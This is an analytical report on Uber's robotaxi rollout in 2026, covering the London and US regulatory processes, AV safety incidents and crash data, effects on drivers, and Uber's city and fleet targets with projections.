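Uber and Wayve used London's existing minicab rules instead of its new permit for driverless services. Private hire trips require a "triple lock" of licenses for the operator, driver and vehicle, all from the same authority. Uber already had an operator's license, and Transport for London (TfL) granted the last license needed when it licensed Wayve's cars, Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

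Under these rules, a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, be ready to take over, and accept legal responsibility for the whole journey, even while Wayve's software is driving (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). TfL has approved a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026).

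The driver makes the service almost certain to lose money. In the yearly accounts above, a robotaxi making 25 trips takes $375 a day in fares. If Uber or Wayve paid drivers $30 an hour for 16 hours a day, wages alone would come to $480. Wayve can therefore use the London service to improve its software and attract customers, but can't yet use it to test whether robotaxis are profitable.

To remove the driver, the companies need three approvals under a scheme that opened in May 2026. The government guidance *Automated passenger service permits*, cited here as *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes the process:

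- The Vehicle Certification Agency has to find that the car can drive itself safely and legally within stated limits, such as certain streets or kinds of weather. The government then adds it to a list of self-driving vehicles.
- The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the proposed service. It also consults the emergency services and any traffic authorities that the service would substantially affect.
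- TfL has six weeks to give or refuse its consent. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats that as consent.

If TfL refuses the application and properly explains why, the application ends, and the law provides no specific right of appeal. If the service goes ahead, passengers are not responsible for how the car drives, and the car's insurer is liable for accidents it causes while driving itself.

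The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, although the law allows up to five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). An investor expecting to recover a car's cost over five years might therefore have permission to use it for only the first year or so. The government plans to bring the full law into force in the second half of 2027.

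Popa reported that by early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London. In *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blamed the delay on technical problems, infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall.

London's elected Assembly has also urged caution. Its Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) concluded that many claimed benefits of AVs were uncertain. The committee heard about cars hesitating and making unexpected maneuvers. It objected that the vehicles on trial can't take wheelchairs, and that older and disabled passengers would have no driver to help them. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide applications but hadn't given a date.

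The government's guidance leaves the safety of the driving software to the national agencies, but the committee wants TfL to consider road danger too. TfL could then refuse a service even if national inspectors had found that its cars drove safely. The committee also wants the government to transfer the licensing power to TfL.

### New York and the federal government

In February 2026 Uber said several regulatory and licensing steps remained between testing and full commercial service in New York City, which provides over a tenth of Uber's American trips. Uber expected reform in New York, Boston and Chicago to take at least several more years.

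This closes off a large part of the market that robotaxis would otherwise enter first. New York accounts for about a third of customer spending in Uber's 20 largest American cities, if its share of Uber's US bookings is similar to its share of trips.

Federal rules add another step for vehicles that lack ordinary controls. Zoox's robotaxi has no rear-view mirrors, windshield wipers or speedometer. Zoox received federal approval to expand its use shortly before Uber's August announcement. Most of Uber's other American partners adapt ordinary cars, which already have these parts.

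The approval doesn't replace state permits. California had given Zoox separate exemptions from inspection rules written for cars with human drivers. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) proposal would make these exemptions unnecessary when neither state nor federal law requires the equipment the vehicle lacks.

### School buses, fire trucks and dark traffic lights

On Uber's August call, Khosrowshahi acknowledged that autonomous vehicles had caused problems around school buses, emergency vehicles and traffic lights that had lost power. Some of the cars involved were on Uber's network.

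Federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The Austin school district reported at least 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses, some after Waymo had updated its software. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

In August 2023, days after the CPUC let Cruise expand its service in San Francisco, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could formally punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet instead.

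In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run its cars without a driver.

Pony.ai, now one of Uber's partners, also lost a California permit after a crash in 2021. Tiny rounding errors caused its software to flag the car's location as wrong and shut down. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles, and federal regulators accepted the repair. California later let it resume testing with a safety driver.

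During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped in the road because traffic lights had gone dark. They eventually finished their trips, and Waymo updated its software to handle blackouts better. The DMV had been learning about such stoppages only from news reports and social media, according to the California State Assembly.

The April rules require companies to report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. Companies must say how long the car was there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once, as Waymo's did in the blackout.

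The DMV can now also order a company to reduce its fleet, its operating area or its hours, or to put a safety operator back in the car. These orders are less severe than revoking a permit, but they could be expensive for Uber when it owns the cars. In the yearly accounts above, each car has about $127 a day in fixed costs. If regulators took 500 of Uber's cars off the road for 90 days, those costs would come to about $5.7 million, less anything Uber saved on cleaning and remote help.

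### What the crash figures can show

AV companies reported 927 crashes to federal regulators in the year before the California State Assembly's June 2026 hearing. Since 2021 they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious.

These totals don't show whether AVs are safer than human drivers. They aren't adjusted for miles driven, and AV companies have to report minor collisions that human drivers often settle without reporting. They also include crashes that other people caused. Among AV crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, 58 percent were rear-end collisions. The driver behind may have been at fault in many of these, but an AV that brakes sharply and unnecessarily can contribute. Federal regulators investigated Cruise over hard braking and closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software.

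A fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers uses crashes per mile, for crashes of similar severity on similar roads. Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers attempted this in 2025, comparing crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries. This is strong evidence in Waymo's favor, although the company's own staff carried out the study.

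The Waymo data can't show much about deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the same distance. Waymo will need several times as many miles before anyone can compare death rates with confidence.

Waymo's record also doesn't show that Uber's other partners are safe. A developer with 200 cars, each driving 73,000 miles a year, would take nearly four years to match the 56.7 million miles in the study. Uber's use of many suppliers therefore makes safety harder to establish, because each developer's fleet accumulates miles more slowly than one large fleet would.

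Operators based their safety claims on studies of American cities, and London's Transport Committee wasn't convinced that the results would carry over to London's complicated streets. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there, also questioned the companies' claims in evidence to the committee.

### Khosrowshahi's argument for slower rules

In August, John Colantuoni of Jefferies asked Khosrowshahi how regulation would affect the spread of AVs. Khosrowshahi replied that politicians had real concerns about jobs, safety and congestion, and that "sometimes you got to slow down to drive sustainable regulation."

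He gave the example of Washington, DC, where officials were discussing AV rules. He said robotaxis can't be allowed to block the streets when the president's or vice president's motorcade passes, so the city needs to work out such problems with everyone affected. He compared this approach with that of AI companies that had rushed to build data centers, used nondisclosure agreements and provoked a public backlash.

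Cruise's history supports him. It won permission to expand in August 2023 and lost its driverless permit within months, and California then passed stricter rules. But the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion on the same day as Cruise's, and Waymo still runs a growing business under its permit, which survived a lawsuit. The companies' different outcomes had more to do with how their cars behaved and how Cruise dealt with the regulator than with how quickly they were approved.

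Solving the motorcade problem may not require much delay either. A California law passed in 2024 lets emergency officials send AV companies an electronic message telling their cars to avoid an area. Washington could require the same and test it before any robotaxi carried a passenger.

Delay can also benefit Uber. In a city without robotaxis, Uber's human drivers face no driverless competition, and Waymo can't use its lead. A two-year pause would give Nuro, Rivian and others time to catch up. Khosrowshahi's argument could still be right, and it would be easy to judge if Uber named the safety conditions it wants a city to set and supported opening the market as soon as any developer, including Waymo, met them.

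Uber can wait for permits more easily now, while almost none of its promised vehicles exist, but its interests may change as it buys more cars. On the earlier assumptions about price and lifespan, 1,000 Lucids waiting for permits would cost their owners $15 million a year in lost value.

### What happens to drivers

Uber had about 10.2 million drivers and couriers in mid-2026. In February it said that Austin and Atlanta had more human drivers than a year earlier and that their average hourly earnings had also risen, and it credited its mix of drivers and robotaxis. It didn't say how large the increases were or how many hours drivers worked.

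The number of drivers and their hourly earnings can both rise while the average driver takes home less. Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers who each work 20 hours a week at $20 an hour, earning $400. A year later it has 1,100 drivers earning $21 an hour, but robotaxis have taken some of the trips and each driver gets only 17 hours of work. The average driver now earns $357 a week, 11 percent less. To find out whether this has happened in Austin, researchers would need data on drivers' weekly earnings, costs and hours, including time spent waiting.

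Drivers can also lose trips to robotaxis without their own total falling, if Uber's rides grow fast enough. If robotaxis provide a fifth of Uber's rides in Austin, as Sacra estimated, total rides there have to grow by 25 percent for human drivers to have as many as before. If robotaxis provided half, total rides would have to double.

Drivers would also lose work in some hours much sooner than in others. The next table uses the imaginary city from earlier, where robotaxis get every ride they can take and drivers get the rest.

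| Robotaxis | Drivers' trips, Saturday | Drivers' trips, Monday | Drivers' share of trips, both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,900 | 4,000 | 100% |
| 25 | 7,700 | 2,800 | 81% |
| 150 | 3,200 | 100 | 26% |
| 300 | 800 | 0 | 6% |

With 25 robotaxis, drivers still have plenty of work on both Monday and Saturday. With 150, they have almost none on Monday, and all their Saturday trips fall within the eight busiest hours. Someone who drives for extra money on weekends might manage, but a full-time driver couldn't make a living from those hours. Uber would have to pay more per trip to keep enough drivers available at peak hours, which would weaken its case for using them instead of spare robotaxis.

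Austin's robotaxi fleet was probably close in size to the 25-car example when Uber reported gains for drivers there, so those gains don't show how drivers would fare alongside a much larger fleet.

The same caution applies worldwide. Uber's 10.2 million drivers and couriers complete 300 million trips a week, or about 29 each. At 25 trips a day per vehicle, the 700 AVs that Uber expected by the end of 2026 would do the work of about 4,200 drivers or couriers, too few to notice in the total. The promised 120,000 would do the work of about 710,000. Many drivers and couriers work part-time, and new demand could replace some of the trips they lose, but the losses would be concentrated in the cities where robotaxis operate.

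TaxiPoint's *DRIVERLESS RIDEHAIL* reported that private hire drivers disrupted a London Assembly meeting on 24 June where the self-driving companies Waymo and Wayve were giving evidence. Drivers told the Transport Committee that they were desperately worried about their livelihoods, and the committee asked Transport for London to seek funding and a fair transition for them. TaxiPoint also reported that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, said his AI and Jobs Taskforce was considering the effects on private hire drivers.

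KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that ride-hailing workers and local officials in California have asked the CPUC to give local leaders control of AVs. Local control would matter to drivers because they can influence a city council more easily than a state commission. It would also force Uber's partners to negotiate with each city, although Uber has more experience of that than most young AV developers.

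London has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers, and the politics of their jobs could affect how quickly robotaxis spread, according to Shihao Fu, an analyst at IDTechEx (*Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets*, The Irish Times, 2026). Wayve's 15 cars don't threaten those jobs yet, since each needs a licensed driver. Transport for London will face a harder decision when a company asks for permission to remove the driver.

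## August to December 2026: launches and the new fleet targets

London and Austin each count as one city towards Uber's 15-city target. Wayve's London service has up to 15 cars, each with a licensed driver on board, while Austin has more than 300 driverless Waymos. At 25 trips per car per day, London's full fleet would provide 375 rides a day and Austin's at least 7,500.

On Uber's August call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what investors should watch over the next 12 months. Khosrowshahi put launches and the number of live cities first, according to Uber's transcript. He wanted cities to open with safety operators and later run without them. Service quality and trips per vehicle came next. Three months later, he gave investors a target for the number of vehicles.

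### From "at least 10" cities to "as many as 15"

In November 2025, Uber expected to have AVs in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026. TipRanks' *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities* quotes the company's list. Uber had already launched in Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh. Arlington, Dallas, Dubai, London, Los Angeles, Munich and the San Francisco Bay Area would follow in 2026 or 2027, with "many more to come". The list didn't include Phoenix, where Uber's customers could still get a Waymo.

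By February the target had changed from a minimum ("at least 10") to a maximum ("as many as 15"), so a final count of 11 would satisfy both.

Uber counted seven live cities in both February and August, although it lost Phoenix in between. The February count included the four cities on the November list, Phoenix, and Dallas, where Uber took robotaxis off its network during the January storms. The seventh was probably Dubai.

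Five of the seven cities in August were Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Riyadh. London and the Bay Area had not opened, and Uber had no robotaxis in Los Angeles, so the other two must come from the remaining cities on the November list: Arlington, Dubai and Munich. Arlington and Dubai are more likely than Munich because Uber was still announcing its deployments in continental Europe that summer.

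If so, Uber opened one city and lost another in six months. It then needed to open eight more in less than five months. *Uber Q2* (2026), a report on the August results by the Indian news agency ANI, gives eight as the planned number.

### City by city

The table gives the latest dated status of each service. Rows marked "due" show Uber's schedule, and those services may not have opened. A dash marks a missing figure. Uber's partner in Dallas is Avride, a developer based in Austin.

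| City | Partner | Status | Vehicles and safety operators | On the November 2025 list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Waymo | Open since March 2025 | Over 300, fully driverless (September 2026) | Yes, as open |
| Atlanta | Waymo | Open since June 2025 | Over 200, fully driverless (September 2026) | Yes, as open |
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | Open by November 2025 | – | Yes, as open |
| Riyadh | WeRide | Open by November 2025 | – | Yes, as open |
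| Dallas | Avride | Open by January 2026 | – | Yes, as planned |
| Dubai | WeRide | Probably open by February 2026 | – | Yes, as planned |
| Arlington | May Mobility | Probably open by August 2026 | – | Yes, as planned |
| Phoenix | Waymo | Opened October 2023, ended May or June 2026 | Fully driverless | No |
| London | Wayve | Licensed August 2026, probably open by September | Up to 15, each with a licensed driver | Yes, as planned |
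| London | Baidu | Due by the end of 2026 | – | Yes, as planned |
| Las Vegas | Zoox | Due by the end of 2026 | – | No |
| Tokyo | Wayve, with Nissan | Due by the end of 2026 | – | No |
| Zagreb | Pony.ai, with Verne | Due by the end of 2026 | – | No |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Nuro and Lucid | Driverless tests since November 2026, public service due in early 2027 | Nearly 100 test vehicles, shared with Houston (August 2026) | Yes, as planned |
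| Houston | Nuro and Lucid | Due by 2027 | Shares the Bay Area's test vehicles | No |
| Los Angeles | Nvidia | Due in 2027 | – | Yes, as planned |
| Munich | – | Planned for 2026 or 2027 | – | Yes, as planned |

### Why 15 was already out of reach on the named launches

In August, Khosrowshahi named six launches in five new cities: the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London (two launches), Tokyo and Zagreb. These would raise the number of live cities from seven to 12. He added "and potentially more", and Uber wrote that it was preparing several American launches for later in the year. It had also announced European deployments with WeRide and Autobrains, a developer of driving software. The remaining three cities would have to come from plans like these.

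The Bay Area launch then slipped from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. The delay matters little in a program that will take years, but it reduces the 2026 total by one city. If every other launch Khosrowshahi named arrived on time, Uber would finish the year in 11 cities, four short of 15.

London's launch is the most likely to have happened roughly on schedule. On 5 August Uber expected Wayve's cars to start there "over the coming weeks". By early September Popa was writing about "London's first robotaxi", which still had a driver in it, so the service had probably opened. If so, Uber had at least eight live cities by early December, provided none of the seven live in August had closed. Las Vegas, Tokyo and Zagreb could raise the number to 11.

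Uber would then have met its original target of at least 10 cities, despite losing Phoenix. That would be a decent result, but Austin and Atlanta have hundreds of driverless cars, while London has only a small supervised trial. A company can raise its city count quickly with supervised trials, but investors can learn little from them about when the robotaxis will make money.

TTNews reports that Uber's executives have said clearly that most of the AV deals will take years to produce results. Khosrowshahi still told analysts to expect "many, many more" markets in 2027, and Nvidia's program alone is supposed to reach 28 cities by 2028. If each of those cities had as many cars as London's trial, they would add 420 vehicles.

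### The results of 4 November

Uber's third-quarter results were strong, but robotaxis contributed almost nothing to them. According to secwatch.observer, revenue rose 10 percent from a year earlier to $14.8 billion, and operating income rose 30 percent. Uber had 215 million monthly customers, 14 percent more than a year before. Trip growth slowed to 16 percent, from 18 percent in the second quarter.

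Szumski reported that customers' spending on deliveries rose 22 percent, to within $1 billion of their spending on rides, which rose 18 percent. Uber's total gross bookings were $59.8 billion, so rides accounted for at most about $30.4 billion. If 700 robotaxis had each made 25 trips a day at $15 a trip for the whole quarter, they would have added $24 million, or 0.08 percent of that $30.4 billion.

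Reports differed on whether the quarter pleased investors. ABC Bourse reported adjusted earnings of 88 cents a share, two cents above analysts' expectations. Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026) gave the same figure but reported that it fell short, presumably because the two used different forecasts. Szumski called the results strong but considered Uber's fourth-quarter profit guidance slightly soft.

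Uber also announced that Jill Hazelbaker, its president and chief corporate affairs officer, would leave on 30 November for a job elsewhere. Uber has to replace her while it is asking cities and national governments to allow robotaxis.

### 700 vehicles, then 2,000

In his statement with the results, Khosrowshahi said Uber was now concentrating on commercial execution. He expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its platform by the end of the year and more than 2,000 "d'ici 2027" ("by 2027"), in ABC Bourse's French version. Trader-Zeitung put the second target at the end of 2027, which is the sensible reading because the start of 2027 would be only a day after the deadline for the first target.

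"Fully autonomous" presumably means the vehicles run without a safety operator. If so, the 700 excludes Wayve's London cars and every other supervised robotaxi, even though their cities count towards the 15. A partner could therefore launch supervised service in more cities without adding to the 700.

Waymo had more than 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta in September, so Uber's other partners had fewer than 200 in total. If Waymo's fleet there stays about the same size, the other partners have to grow from under 200 driverless vehicles to about 1,500 during 2027. That is at least a sevenfold increase, which is much harder to achieve than the headline target of a little less than tripling the whole fleet.

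Supplying the cars should be the easy part. Uber needs about 1,300 more in 2027, which is 11 percent of what Lucid would build in a year at its third-quarter pace. At $75,000 each, they would cost $98 million, or about 4 percent of Uber's third-quarter free cash flow of $2.54 billion.

The difficulty is getting the cars on the road without drivers. Nuro has to launch in the Bay Area and then Houston, and it needs permits before it can charge for driverless rides. Nvidia's partners are due to start in 2027 and Rivian in 2028, while the Chinese developers can add cars mainly abroad. If Nuro's public launch slips beyond the spring, Uber will have only a few months to add several hundred cars in the United States.

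At this scale, robotaxis also can't do much to ease the driver shortage abroad that worries Szumski. Even 2,000 robotaxis, each making 25 trips a day, would do the work of about 12,000 of Uber's 10.2 million drivers and couriers.

### What became of the $10 billion and the 120,000

The statements ABC Bourse quoted from Khosrowshahi and Krishnamurthy don't mention the $10 billion or the 120,000 robotaxis. Khosrowshahi gave the two new fleet targets, and Krishnamurthy spoke about strict criteria for investment. They didn't lower or withdraw the earlier figures. Both figures cover several years, so Uber had no particular reason to restate them every quarter.

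The new targets are still more useful than the old ones because they have dates. The target of 120,000 vehicles "over the coming years" has no deadline, so nobody can say that Uber has missed it. Investors will know by early 2027 whether Uber reached 700 vehicles, and a year later whether it passed 2,000.

The plan is at an early stage. The 700 vehicles are 0.6 percent of 120,000, and 2,000 is 1.7 percent. These shares overstate Uber's progress, since most of the 700 are Waymos, which are not part of the deals that seem to make up the 120,000.

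### The September job cuts

Uber cut jobs in September, and some headlines linked the cuts to its robotaxi spending. But when John Colantuoni of Jefferies had asked a month earlier what allowed Uber to hire fewer people than planned, Krishnamurthy credited AI tools and reviews of how the company was organized.

He said nearly all of Uber's engineers were using AI to write code and, by Uber's measure, each was producing twice as much as before. He cautioned that there was "a lot more nuance to this" and that Uber didn't want to get ahead of itself. He also expected AI to reduce the cost of customer support. Uber had already cut staff by about 10 to 20 percent in "a couple of organizations" during the second quarter, and he described the savings as modest.

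He said Uber could put some of the savings back into its marketplace to benefit customers, drivers and couriers. He didn't mention robotaxis, but he was speaking before the September cuts. Those cuts could still be connected to the robotaxi spending, since Uber can use money saved on salaries for anything.

But job cuts would be an inefficient way to fund the plan. If Uber spread the $10 billion over five years, it would need $2 billion a year. Assuming an average employee costs $250,000 a year, it would have to cut 8,000 jobs to save that much. Uber generates five times that $2 billion in free cash flow each year, and its AV spending will stay small until partners have vehicles to deliver. The headlines are more defensible if they mean that Uber is choosing to spend more on robotaxis and less on staff, which is true of its budget whatever the reason for the cuts.

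### How long it takes to get from 2,000 to 120,000

If Uber has 2,000 vehicles at the end of 2027, the fleet will have to grow 60-fold to reach 120,000.

| Growth each year | Years needed | Uber reaches 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 37 percent | 13.0 | End of 2040 |
| 50 percent | 10.1 | Early 2038 |
| Doubles | 5.9 | Late 2033 |
| Multiplies by 2.9 (Uber's target for 2027) | 3.9 | Late 2031 |
| Triples | 3.7 | Autumn 2031 |

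Waymo's fleet has been growing at roughly the same rate of 37 percent a year. It had more than 3,000 vehicles when it recalled their software in December 2025 and at least 3,800 nine months later. Both numbers are minimums, and Waymo was introducing a new vehicle at the time, so its actual growth rate could be quite different. Its rides in California grew by 50 percent in the year to September. Uber can grow faster because it starts from a smaller fleet and has many suppliers, but it would have to keep up that pace long after its fleet had passed Waymo's current size.

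Waymo's departure would make the task harder. Suppose its 500 cars leave Uber's network when the contract ends in May 2028. For the total to double to 4,000 vehicles by the end of that year, the fleets of Uber's other partners would have to grow from 1,500 to 4,000, a factor of 2.7. Reaching 120,000 from 1,500 would require 80 times as many vehicles, which would take until spring 2034 if the number doubled every year.

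The partners' schedules rule out the fastest rows of the table. The 120,000 seems to include all 50,000 of Rivian's R2s, but Rivian and Uber expect only "thousands" of them on the road by the end of 2031. Even if every other partner delivered all of its vehicles by then, the total would be below 80,000. Lucid's first 20,000 cars were meant to take six years, and Waabi has no dates.

For the fleet to reach 120,000 in 2033, Rivian would have to deliver at least 40,000 robotaxis in two years, under a purchase that the companies can't begin to negotiate until 2030. Even if the technology works, delivering the vehicles will probably take seven years or more, longer than the "next few years" Krishnamurthy spoke of in August.

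### Compared with the whole market

S&P Global Mobility forecasts roughly 500,000 robotaxi sales in 2035. Uber's 120,000 vehicles would be about a quarter of that year's sales, so a fleet of this size looks quite possible by the second half of the 2030s. If each car lasts five years, Uber's network would need 24,000 new ones a year to replace those that wear out, or about 5 percent of the 2035 forecast.

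The earlier dates are harder to reconcile with the forecast. If robotaxi sales grow by 50 percent a year until they reach 500,000 in 2035, the industry would sell about 222,000 in 2033. If Uber's fleet doubles every year, reaching 120,000 in 2033 would require adding 56,000 vehicles that year, a quarter of the industry's sales. If sales instead double every year, the industry would sell only 125,000 in 2033, and Uber's network would need 45 percent of them.

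Tripling would be even less plausible. Uber's network would have to add 66,000 vehicles in 2031, when the industry would sell about 99,000 if sales were growing by 50 percent a year, or 31,000 if they were doubling each year. S&P's actual path to 2035 may differ from both. Many of the vehicles will presumably be sold in China, where Uber has no ride service, which would leave fewer for other markets.

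Uber also has to find places to run 120,000 robotaxis. Waymo's largest fleet, in the Bay Area, had just over 1,200 cars in September. Uber would need about 100 fleets of that size. It sells rides in far more than 100 cities, but few are as dense and rich as San Francisco. Uber could put several thousand robotaxis in each of its biggest cities instead, but they would be harder to keep busy.
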